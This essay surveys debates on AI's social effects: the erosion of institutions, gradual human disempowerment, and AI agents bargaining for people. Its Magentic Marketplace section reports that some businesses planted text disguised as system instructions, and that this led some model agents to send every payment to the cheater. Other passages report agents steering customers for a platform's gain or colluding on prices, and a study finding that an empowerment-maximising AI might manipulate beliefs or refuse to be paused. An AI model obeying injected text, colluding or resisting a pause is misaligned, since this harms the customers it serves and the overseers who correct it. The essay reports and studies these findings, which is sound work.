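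Agents also make the loss of expertise more likely. A clerk who gets a draft from a chatbot still has to find the documents, check the citations and deal with the parties. An agent can do much of that work too, which leaves the clerk less to learn from.

AI's ability to act adds more to some worries about isolation than to others. Hartzog and Silbey warn that people who have AI agents buy their everyday goods will no longer talk to the local grocer or pharmacist. Agents do replace this contact in a way that a chatbot that only gives advice does not. But the ability to act adds little to worries about AI flattering people or keeping them company, since a chatbot can already do both.

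Other parts of the case also apply to AI systems that don't take actions. A risk score that a judge always follows is as hard to explain as an agent's decision, and anyone can flood the press with articles using a simple text generator. The objection that AI only looks backwards is weaker for agents, because an agent can look up yesterday's ruling. Agents can also record their steps, which could give an appeal court more information than a score alone, although the record wouldn't by itself justify the decision.

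### Perlman's reply

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, answered Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026 with *A Response to "How AI Destroys Institutions"*. (Perlman disclosed that Claude had helped to draft the text, though nearly all the points were Perlman's own.) Perlman thinks they never quite say what they are comparing institutions with when they claim that AI damages them, which such a claim requires. In the abstract, reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Perlman argues that they seem to have in mind institutions as they ought to work, and therefore overstate some risks and miss ways in which AI might help with existing failures.

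The comparison matters most for people who now get no help. Many people with a legal problem cannot afford a lawyer, and some do not know that the law offers them a remedy. Perlman argues that their realistic alternative to imperfect AI assistance is no assistance, not a competent lawyer. According to an analysis of the legal industry in AI as Normal Technology, however, AI may make legal documents cheaper to produce without getting clients the results they want. Whether AI helps these clients depends on how courts and the legal profession respond.

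Hartzog and Silbey anticipated some of this. They admit that institutions "have been fragile and ineffective for some time", and explain in a footnote that removing AI would not necessarily fix them. They claim that adding AI makes them worse. This implicitly compares them with the same flawed institutions without AI, which is a fair comparison. But they spend most of the article on how courts and universities ought to work, and say little about how badly the existing ones fail or whether AI could fix any of those failures.

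In March 2026, *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026) came closest to an answer by discussing the tension between the article's sweeping diagnosis and its more modest remedies. For example, the article proposes banning facial recognition surveillance and the bulk sale of personal data, but neither ban would stop a judge from relying on a chatbot. The discussion also covered the case for building tools for particular institutions instead of using general-purpose AI. If a tool designed for courts could preserve reasons and appeals, the harm would depend on which AI a court uses and how. That is close to Perlman's position that people should distinguish carefully among different uses.

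### A fair comparison

A fair comparison of human and AI decisions has to include what happens after a decision as well as how often the decision is right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials at a benefits office wrongly refuse 100 people a year. Half of them win on appeal because the refusal letter gave a reason they could rebut, so 50 wrongly go without benefits. An AI system wrongly refuses only 60 people but gives no usable reason, and one in ten wins on appeal. That leaves 54 people without benefits, so the AI system does slightly more harm even though it is more accurate.

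This is Hartzog and Silbey's point about accountability in a form that researchers could measure. But suppose also that the officials are so slow that another 20 people with valid claims give up waiting. Then 70 people go without under the officials and 54 under the AI, assuming the AI has no such delays. Comparing the AI with an ideal office that has no backlog would lead to the wrong conclusion about this office.

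The balance may also change over the years, as officials who no longer decide cases become worse at correcting them. Comparing an institution before and after it adopts AI is not enough, because many were already in decline. Horwitz wonders whether AI only speeds up an existing decline, and points to the *New York Times* in 2020, when the publisher gave way to reporters who objected to decisions by the head of the opinion pages, a separate department. A better test would be to follow similar offices that adopt AI at different times, and record how many wrong decisions survive appeal, how long people wait, and how well staff decide cases when the system is down.

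Hartzog and Silbey could reply that such a study would take too long. Horwitz suggests that they are applying the precautionary principle, which justifies acting against a catastrophic and irreversible threat before the evidence is complete, while Perlman is doing ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The precautionary argument needs a reason to think that institutions could not recover, but a footnote in Hartzog and Silbey's own article gives a counterexample. When commercial databases offered law schools cheap access on condition that they train students on the companies' products, schools responded by building free public collections of law. But they could do so because they still had people who knew how to organize legal information, the kind of expertise that Hartzog and Silbey expect AI to erode.

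## The view that people will gradually lose influence

While Hartzog and Silbey worry about institutions whose staff stop using their own judgment, Jan Kulveit and five co-authors worry about the people those institutions exist to serve. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people's participation as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI replaces that participation, the pressure to serve people weakens. In this account, people could gradually lose influence without a sudden breakthrough or an AI that seeks power.

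A conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, distinguishes explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, from the implicit pressure people exert by being needed. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told 80,000 Hours, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." For example, a government that drives away its doctors and engineers becomes poorer whether or not it holds elections.

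### What people would stop providing

In the economy, people would stop providing labor. Economists often object that there will always be some work for people, because even a less productive worker has something worth trading. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but thinks the trouble of employing people could outweigh the gain. Few firms would want to hire a 12-year-old at a dollar an hour, even if it were legal, and adults may come to look equally unreliable compared with AI. People without jobs can't strike, and unless they have other income, firms have little reason to make what those people want. This is a forecast, and Anthropic's unemployment comparison does not yet support it.

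States need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials. They also have to avoid revolt. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) models a ruling elite that redistributes just enough to make revolt not worthwhile. Revolution never happens in the model, but the threat of it determines how much people get. Because the threat comes and goes, a promise made under pressure is credible only if it becomes an institution, such as the right to vote. The paper cites research by Aidt and Jensen showing that the extension of voting rights in European countries between 1820 and 1938 tracked signs of a revolutionary threat. By the same logic, an automated army that could defeat any revolt would remove the elite's reason to share.

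A less familiar argument is that AI could weaken the selection that has kept culture roughly compatible with human survival. Groups with self-destructive customs have tended to die out or copy more successful groups. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex. If machines could keep a society rich and well defended whatever its people believed, such customs would be more likely to last. AI would also produce much of what people read and watch, and AI agents would exchange ideas with each other. Competition can already produce culture that few people endorse. Viewers regret the hours they spend on short videos, and the makers know it, but anyone who switches to long educational videos loses views. Makers would face the same pressure even if each had an obedient AI.

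### A state that no longer depends on wages

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state taxes wages at 40% and income from capital at 20%. AI then doubles the country's output, but most of the income goes to the owners of AI and other capital.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Capital income | 40 | 180 |
| Tax from wages | 24 | 8 |
| Tax from capital | 8 | 36 |
| Total revenue | 32 | 44 |
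| Share of revenue from wages | 75% | 18% |

With AI, the state has more money than before and needs its workers much less. Before AI, it would have lost at least 75% of its revenue if they had all stopped working, and probably more, because machines would have stood idle. With AI, it would lose 18% if they all stopped, provided the AI could run without them.

The state also has less financial reason to invest in people. Before AI, a training program that cost 2 and raised wages by 10% would bring in 2.4 in extra tax, more than it cost. After AI, the same program would bring in only 0.8, while spending 2 on power plants that raised capital income by 10% would bring in 3.6. Voters could still insist on the training program, but the finance ministry would no longer have its own reason to support it.

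Higher taxes on capital could restore the state's revenue, but they would make the state depend even less on workers. In the example, revenue falls from 32% of output to 22%. A capital tax of about 31% would restore it, but almost 88% of revenue would then come from capital.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models a much milder shift using 2023 data from the European Union. In its main scenario, capital takes over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12% and wages rise, but if public services keep up with demand, the deficit rises by nearly 1% of the economy's value added. Almost all of that rise comes from income moving to capital, which EU countries tax less than labor. If governments instead hold services at today's level, the deficit falls by 1.5% of value added. The effect on the budget therefore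 depends on a political choice. The model supports the claim about tax revenue but doesn't test whether people lose their influence over such choices.

### How losses in one area weaken the others

People often use one kind of influence to make up for losing another. Workers who lose their wages can vote for benefits, and citizens with a bad government can strike or fund the opposition. But relying on the state to replace wages makes it more important to keep control of it. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. People who live on benefits may not survive a cut that someone with a job could. Duvenaud expects groups in that position to campaign constantly for a larger share, which would make politics less stable and give governments a motive to limit participation.

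Changes in culture could weaken the political response. In the model in *Polarization by Design* (2025), an elite pays to shape public opinion. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, a single elite moves the public towards polarization faster, because a divided public is cheaper to sway later. Competition between two elites can reverse this effect. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts in culture, because culture forms the values that people use to govern the economy and the state. If so, protecting incomes would not be enough to stop it. The paper's main evidence is the effect of social media algorithms on politics, which researchers still dispute.

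Lost influence could also become harder to regain over time. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), by Subramanyam Sahoo, argues that taking back control becomes too difficult once institutions have lost their expertise.

The feedback could also work in people's favor. Tom Davidson, who has studied how AI could enable coups, asks in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* why three areas that start in fairly good condition wouldn't keep one another that way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. People who expect to lose their influence may organize to prevent it, and Jedlička thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before it arrives. This objection is most persuasive for the early stages, while governments still need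 workers and soldiers. Later, people would have lost much of the leverage that makes resistance effective.

### Why people would delegate anyway

Once AI surgeons are safer than human ones, a hospital that insists on human surgeons looks irresponsible. Each decision to delegate to AI can be right for the patient, customer or citizen concerned, even if these decisions together leave people with little influence.

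Competition can also push people to delegate when they would rather not, just as it leads firms to automate too much in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Two rival countries may both want officials to approve important military decisions. But a country that drops this requirement can act faster than its rival, and neither wants to be slower, so both drop it. Under the assumptions of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), the race to develop AI has the same structure. Davidson is more hopeful, because a small number of leaders would face this choice repeatedly and could punish anyone who broke an agreement.

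An agreement would have to include every competitor strong enough to gain by staying out. The parties would have to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating, and each would need a way to check that the others were complying. Cheaters would have to lose more than they gained. *The Tragedy of Productivity* points out that no global authority can enforce such an agreement, and that developers can copy models and train new ones in secret.

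Under one proposal, an AI system that both sides can inspect would enforce the agreement. Duvenaud supports developing this technology but warns that AI systems might be able to use it more easily than people can. Davidson says a country may not let a rival's AI inspect its systems until it has verified that AI. Strong enforcement might also mean giving an AI military power, a much larger delegation than most of those the agreement would prevent.

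### Keeping ownership and votes

People can own companies without having jobs. Davidson argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the human owners of capital, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. But Davidson expects wealth to become very concentrated, so most people could still lose influence while a small group keeps it. On this view, humanity as a whole stays in control, and the danger is that some people gain power over others.

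In a reply to Davidson, Kulveit points out that property rights and taxes both depend on the state, so people would need to keep control of it. Formal power can also outlast real power. Britain's tax agency still collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objects that British kings lost their power through rebellion and the threat of it. The example therefore doesn't show that power slips away unnoticed.

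*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) describes how people can lose control over decisions while keeping the formal right to make them. It draws on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguish this formal right from real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. An AI system that chooses which options a manager sees can gain real authority even though the manager still signs off. Ministers and voters could lose authority in the same way. The right to approve decisions therefore protects people only if they can also find out which options the AI left out.

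### Agents that defend their principals

An agent could warn the person it works for about a harmful law, or explain how to vote against it. Davidson thinks that handing decisions to AI that is more competent than people and shares their goals might increase people's effective control, so refusing to do it could be a grave mistake. Duvenaud calls such AI the biggest reason for hope. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports simulations in which AI delegates took part in collective decisions on people's behalf. With the delegates, influence was more equal, and the results matched those of full turnout.

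Good advice may not be enough if people can't coordinate. Duvenaud gives the example of a world war that everyone can see coming and nobody manages to stop. Governments might also refuse to let citizens have fully loyal agents. They have good reason to ban agents from helping to build bombs, but they might also ban agents from helping to organize an effective protest.

The outcome also depends on whom a government's own AI serves. Kulveit argues that if it serves the state as an organization, officials may end up approving decisions they no longer control. If it serves the president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials who foresaw this wouldn't change the AI's goals.

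They also disagree about how likely this is. Davidson guesses that, if developers can make AI do what people want, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers it the default outcome even if developers can do this, provided nothing more dramatic goes wrong first. Duvenaud gives a 70% to 80% chance that almost everything he values will be gone by 2100, counting both gradual and sudden causes. Much of that estimate depends on values, and it falls to 5% or 10% if a flourishing world of competing AIs counts as a good outcome.

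### The comparison with oil states

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI to a rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison but overstates it by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman.

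Norway also has a great deal of oil and remains a prosperous democracy. *Margin Play* (2026), a study of oil exploration in Brazil, cites research that attributes the difference between Norway and Nigeria to institutions built before or alongside the oil industry. It also cites a study of 3,800 African districts in which resource income did more good where institutions were stronger. Countries with strong institutions today may therefore cope better with income from AI. But Norway, like every other oil state, still needs people to run its hospitals, army and oil fields, so none of these countries shows what happens when a government needs almost nobody.

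### How much AI would have to replace

People keep some leverage as long as the economy or the army can't run without them. If AI depended on a few thousand engineers, those engineers could refuse to work, but everyone else would have little to withhold. Most people could therefore lose influence well before AI replaced everyone, though all humans would lose it only if AI did nearly everything that matters.

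*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that harm could begin while many people still have jobs. People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, the economy and culture could drift away from what people want.

However, dependence on AI need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic way to regain it. A country that could retrain its officials within ten years would not meet that definition, even if AI ran its government today.

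### Remedies and ways to measure influence

Kulveit and colleagues want to limit the growth of AI's influence and strengthen human influence, for example by requiring human oversight of important decisions and taxing income from AI. They regard limits on AI as a stopgap, because competition would keep pushing firms and countries to abandon them. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud said that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible way for human interests to survive the arrival of very advanced AI.

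The position paper on token taxes proposes taxing AI use and argues that governments should act before they lose their incentive to serve citizens. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that such a tax would eventually raise very little, because income would go to the owners of scarce hardware rather than the owners of AI software. It compares two longer-lasting remedies. Universal basic capital gives everyone a share of capital, while a universal basic income funded by a tax on capital could pay people the same amount. But the government would have to keep raising the basic income in line with capital income, and owners of capital would have reason to lobby against that. Giving people capital avoids this yearly political dispute, although they would still need the state to protect their property.

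A government could also save the money in a public fund. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), paying the tax out to households reduces inequality most, while saving it builds a public stake in the automated economy. But a fund would give the government another source of income that doesn't depend on its citizens, so the fund would help them only if they still controlled the government.

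Researchers have to define a loss of influence before they can detect it. Some of Kulveit's co-authors are developing a Gradual Disempowerment Index, a set of concrete questions for forecasters. Duvenaud illustrates the difficulty with falling rates of sexually transmitted disease, which could mean that public health has improved or that people no longer meet. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal definition and for studies that follow changes over time.

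*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares mathematical measures of power. One, called POWER, averages how well someone could do across many possible goals. It gives a high score even to a person who receives large rewards whatever they do, such as a citizen with generous benefits and no vote. Another, called empowerment, measures how much a person's actions can change the future. It avoids that problem but doesn't account for whether the person can get what they want.

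A good measure of human power could still be dangerous as a goal for AI. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) designs an AI system to increase a measure of total human power, and finds that the system might have reason to manipulate people's beliefs or refuse to let them pause it. Using such measures only to monitor society avoids giving AI those incentives. A simple version would record how often governments reverse policies that most citizens oppose, how long that takes, and whether either changes as revenue moves from wages to capital.

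## The view that agents will make bargaining and representation cheaper

The hopeful case for agents is that they could help people who already have little influence, whereas gradual disempowerment is about influence that people could lose. For example, a customer may give up on a refund because the company never answers the phone. If an agent can search, compare, negotiate and complain for that customer at almost no cost, the customer gets a kind of representation that mostly wealthy people and large firms could afford before.

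The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because of transaction costs, the costs of a deal beyond its price. Hiring staff can be cheaper than negotiating a separate contract for every task. Shahidi and colleagues write that agents may soon do most of the work behind these costs very cheaply, including learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side complies. They expect people to use agents where they now pay a realtor or a recruiter, but think the bigger change may come from people using agents for things they would otherwise never attempt.

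### A refund of $40

In an invented example, a company owes a customer $40, and getting it back takes two hours of calls and forms. If the customer values an hour at $25, the claim costs $50 in time, so it isn't worth making even if it is certain to succeed. An agent might need five minutes of the customer's time, worth about $2, and $1 of computing. If the claim has a 70% chance of success, it brings in $28 on average and costs $3, for a gain of $25. At those odds, using the agent lowers the smallest claim worth making from about $71 to about $4.

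Agents also change the company's incentives. Suppose it overcharges 1,000 customers by $40 each, and handling a claim costs it $15. If 50 customers complain and 35 win, refunds and handling cost the company $2,150, and it keeps $37,850 of the $40,000. If 900 complain through agents and 630 win, the cost is $38,700 and the company keeps $1,300. A company that expects this has little reason to overcharge anyone, so customers without agents benefit as well, unless the company can tell who they are and overcharge only them.

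### Patience, privacy and better matches

People usually want a negotiation to end because their time is valuable, and the less patient side tends to get the worse deal. In a standard model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two sides take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value for each side with every round. If the sum loses 20% of its value per round for a customer and 5% for a company, a customer who makes the first offer gets about 21% of the sum. If an agent reduces the customer's loss to 5% per round, the customer gets about 51%. Shahidi and colleagues add that agents can hold many negotiations at once and start very early, for example by asking in January 2026 about a summer rental for 2027.

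But a side's share depends on how patient it is relative to the other side. If the company then gets an agent that cuts its own loss to 1%, the customer's share falls to about 17%, less than at the start.

Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe a related danger in *An Economy of AI Agents*. People have long gained an advantage in bargaining by sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are. They can only choose among the human negotiators available, but they could make an AI agent as stubborn as they like. If both sides do this, deals that would have helped both may fail.

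Agents could also ask questions that people are afraid to ask. A job applicant may want to know about maternity leave but worry that asking will count against her. If every applicant's agent asks every question the law allows, the employer learns nothing about her from the question. Shahidi and colleagues also hope for better ways to match workers with jobs. A method published in 1962 produces matches in which no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the match they got. It needs full rankings of the options, which few people have the patience to write, but an agent could produce one from a description of what the person wants.

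These benefits depend on how accurately the agent represents what its user wants. Shahidi and colleagues note that someone selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI stand-ins search for partners on people's behalf among an unlimited number of candidates. In the model, when enough characteristics matter, small errors in representing each person add up, and people do better by meeting just two others themselves. The case for agents is therefore stronger for refunds and phone bills than for choosing a home or a spouse.

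Easier search may not lower prices either. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't. Firms may respond to agents by making their prices harder to compare. They may also learn from an agent exactly what a customer wants and charge that customer more.

### When agents equalize and when they widen gaps

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, study the unequal outcomes that arise because some people have agents and others don't, or because some have better agents or more of them. A tenant without an agent might write to five landlords in an evening, while a tenant with one could write to every landlord in the city. A better agent might also negotiate a lower rent, and an investor with hundreds of agents could bid on every building that comes up for sale.

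Agents narrow gaps most easily where the result doesn't depend on anyone else's agent. A family that qualifies for a fixed housing benefit gets the same amount however good its neighbor's agent is. Once a free agent can fill in the form correctly, an expensive one adds little. Sharp and colleagues think falling computing costs could make "good enough" agents widely available. People who now struggle most with official forms would then gain the most.

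When people compete for the same thing, an adequate agent may not be enough. Only one person can rent a particular apartment, so it matters whose agent is better or faster. Providers already tend to charge more for better reasoning and quicker responses. If everyone upgrades, they may all pay more without changing their relative positions.

How well an agent serves a customer also depends on who provides it. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that customers bring with them from agents that a platform lends them. A platform's agent is easy to use and has good information about the stock, but it may steer customers towards products that earn the platform more, and may never check for cheaper products elsewhere. An independent agent avoids that conflict of interest, but it can only work on platforms that allow it, and some already block outside agents.

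### A simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers mostly at Microsoft, simulated a market in which agents acted for both customers and businesses. Each customer's agent had to order a meal or hire a contractor. A request listed one to three items and one or two other requirements, such as outdoor seating. The agent could search for businesses, question their agents and pay. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

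The main commercial models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. When the market showed each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini came close to the best possible result. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, but the commercial models still did better than simply picking the cheapest business with the right menu.

When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see, whereas Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to search exhaustively where people have to sample.

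Agents also accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying first, although it was only about 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. This doesn't hurt customers when the offers are equally good, but if agents do the same when offers differ, a business can gain more by replying faster than by improving its food or lowering its prices.

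The researchers also had some businesses cheat by inventing awards and reviews or by using text disguised as system instructions to buy from them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. The fake instructions often made GPT-4o and two small open models send every payment to the cheating business.

The newest models in this experiment are from the second half of 2025, and today's are far more capable, so these rates may be out of date. The agents also had no chance to learn from a bad purchase, as a returning customer would.

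### When one side has a stronger agent

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), agents haggled over real consumer products, and the more capable ones got better deals. Some buyers' agents exceeded their budgets or offered more than the retail price. Others had generous budgets and settled too soon, so customers could lose money by telling an agent how much they could spend.

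Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents with real people and their belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and each had $100 to spend. For a week their agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting them. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model, and two gave each person an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People carried out the deals from one of the Opus-only versions, in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

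In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Across all four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences were large relative to the median price of $12. One buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike sold through Opus and $38 for the same bike sold through Haiku.

People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice that it was weaker. Participants rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. Customers normally leave a bad service, but they won't if they can't tell that it is bad. Independent tests would help people identify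 weak agents more than customer reviews would.

Telling an agent to haggle aggressively made no significant difference to sales or prices once Anthropic accounted for the asking price. This is mildly encouraging for people who are bad at giving instructions. But the participants were volunteers dealing with colleagues, and nobody had designed an agent to exploit them. A customer facing a company's best agent may lose more than these participants did.

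Two later studies found further weaknesses. One of them, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), compared agents with theoretically rational negotiators in supply-chain deals. When the seller made the first offer, the agents reached a deal 99.4% of the time and achieved 96% of the possible gains before counting delay. But they took an average of three rounds, against 1.5 for the rational negotiators. After the cost of delay, the agents had 66% of the gains left and the rational negotiators had 93%. An agent's willingness to keep bargaining therefore doesn't help its principal if the principal needs the goods soon. More capable models did better and were less likely to accept a deal that left their own side worse off.

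In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), Salesforce researchers found that agents understood the information they were given about what the other side wanted, but did not reliably use it to get more for themselves. The opening offers largely determined the final terms. A customer may therefore gain more by setting a sensible first offer than by giving the agent a detailed account of the seller's priorities.

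### When everyone's agent complains

At $3 a claim, weak claims become worth making too. A 10% chance of getting $40 is worth $4 on average, so an agent might dispute every purchase. The company in the example would spend $15 on each claim, including those it rejected, and customers with good claims would wait longer. Shahidi and colleagues expect this kind of crowding wherever agents make it easy to apply, bid or post, as they already do with job applications. Crowding may also affect courts and scientific journals.

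One remedy is to make each attempt cost something, such as a $5 deposit that customers lose if the claim fails. A claim would then be worth making only if its chance of success were above about 18%. The customer with a 70% chance would still gain $23.50 on average, while the customer with a 10% chance would lose $3.50 on average and so wouldn't claim. But a deposit is hardest on people who can't spare $5, and a company that set its own deposit could make it high enough to deter valid claims.

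Some charges of this kind already exist. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, lets site owners charge AI agents that collect their content. Shahidi and colleagues expect social media platforms to consider charging for posts as well.

Charging for access favors people with money, so another option is to ration it directly. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) suggests caps and priority queues in case the agents of well-resourced users take all the available appointments. A cap works only if the platform knows which agents belong to the same person.

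### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can keep prices high without agreeing to, which economists call tacit collusion. Suppose two sellers each sell 50 units a day at a profit of $10 a unit, so each earns $500 a day. If one lowers its price by $2, it takes all 100 sales and earns $800 that day. The next day the other matches the cut, and from then on each earns $400 a day. After four days the first seller has made $2,000, the same as if it had left its price alone. After that it falls behind, so a seller that expects its rival to match a cut keeps its price high.

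Agents could make such price cuts even less attractive. The seller that cuts first gains only until its rival responds, and an agent can respond in seconds instead of a day.

Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent pricing algorithms, some of them built on language models, ended up charging more than competitive prices. They also cite evidence from German gas stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. One explanation is that the algorithms don't experiment enough. An algorithm that tries a low price at a bad moment may rate low prices as unprofitable and stop testing them. Research that Hadfield and Koh cite suggests that forcing algorithms to experiment more moves prices back towards the competitive level.

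A company that supplies agents to competing sellers could also profit by making agents that are good at jointly keeping prices high. Regulators would find little evidence of collusion in the sellers' messages, because the sellers would never have discussed prices. Customers' agents could lower prices by comparing more offers, but they would have little effect if they accepted the first offer they got.

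### When agents make the same mistake

In a large market, mistakes matter less if they are independent. Suppose 1,000 agents estimate what a product is worth to their principals, and each estimate is typically $5 too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the average is typically wrong by only about 16 cents. But if all the agents run the same model and overestimate by $5, the average is also $5 too high, and the price leads producers to overestimate how much people want the product. Hadfield and Koh warn that prices could then stop reflecting what people want.

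Using different models helps only if their errors differ. Every model in the Magentic experiment favored the first offer, so a market that mixed them would still have given an advantage to whoever made an offer fastest.

Shared errors are more dangerous when agents react to one another faster than people can step in. In the 2010 "flash crash", about $1 trillion of share value disappeared in 15 minutes, and automated trading probably made the fall worse. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect similar risks from "high-frequency negotiation", in which personal agents bargain constantly because each principal wants the best deal.

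Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping agents' markets partly separate from the rest of the economy. Agents could trade in their own currency, and rules on exchanging it for ordinary money would limit how far a crash could spread. Complete separation would make the market useless, because agents must eventually buy things from the ordinary economy, such as a hotel room. Partial separation is difficult because no single company or government can impose it. The researchers expect that, without a deliberate effort to separate the markets, agents will trade in the ordinary economy.

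### Rules, identity and disputes

Agents can also cause trouble when they cooperate. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a 2026 test in which agents coordinated towards goals nobody had assigned. Törnberg concludes that making each agent behave well on its own won't be enough, and that agents will need institutions designed for them.

Courts and markets depend on people being able to identify who made a deal. Companies generally have to register with a state before they can sue in its courts, and Hadfield and Koh want a similar register for agents. One version would link every agent that signs a contract to a person or company legally responsible for the agent. But the law seldom holds people liable for harm they could not have foreseen, and someone who tells an agent to "go make $1 million" may foresee very little of what it does. Shahidi and colleagues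 describe an alternative in which developers are liable regardless of fault. A 2024 European Union directive already extends product liability to software, including its updates.

The law could also treat an agent as a legal person, like a corporation, with assets that a court could seize. The owner would then have a reason to keep those assets small. If an agent with $1,000 caused $50,000 of damage, its victims could recover only $1,000 from it, so the law would probably have to require insurance or a minimum amount of assets.

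Platforms may also need to know how many people are behind a large number of agents. If a platform bans someone for sending spam, that person can open another account. Shahidi and colleagues discuss systems that prove each user is a different human, including one that scans people's irises. Such systems could enforce limits on how many claims or appointments each person can make, but they work well only if most people join.

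A record of past behavior would help people avoid agents that cheat. However, an owner can copy or replace an agent with a bad record, so Törnberg wants to hold the person or organization that operates it responsible. Hadfield and Koh add that if records are permanent, an agent that broke a contract by accident might never get another, and business could concentrate on a few agents with long records.

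Törnberg's proposals for settling disagreements use the example of a scientific journal for AI agents. The journal would record the reasons for its decisions and allow independent appeals. Reviewers would come from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and would give their opinions before seeing anyone else's. Operators would earn credits by reviewing and spend them to submit papers, so reviewing would grow with submissions. Some of this would also apply to a refund dispute between two agents. If the model that rejected the claim also heard the appeal, it might well repeat any mistake it had made.

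Tomašev and colleagues suggest a way to share scarce goods more fairly, based on an idea by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Everyone gets the same amount of a special currency, and their agents bid with it for things such as computing time or holiday bookings. Someone who gives up a popular hotel room could receive some currency from the person who gets it, and spend it on something that matters more to them. The aim is for nobody to prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Equal budgets remove the advantage of being rich, but people whose agents bid more skillfully would still have an advantage. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets also do nothing for people who have no agent.

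Developers have so far built more tools that let agents trade than rules to govern that trade. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) lists several shared standards that let agents find, message and pay one another. Ruan also checked OpenClaw, an open network of independently run agents, against a list of 64 functions that a society supposedly needs, and found at most 19% of them. That percentage means little, because the list comes from a general sociological theory and includes functions, such as kinship, that agents may not need. Ruan's more useful finding is that there was plenty of technical infrastructure but almost no active governance.

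Nobody knows yet which rules would work, since agents may not respond to penalties or reputation as people do. Törnberg proposes placing matched groups of agents under different rules and comparing the results. Researchers could use this method to test a deposit or a cap in a simulated market before it applied to real customers.

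## The view that human and organizational change will set the pace

An agent that can win a $40 refund has little effect until customers trust it with their accounts and companies agree to deal with it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think delays like these will determine how fast AI changes society. They set out this view in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the current version in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects more than the technology will.

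### What changed between 2025 and 2026

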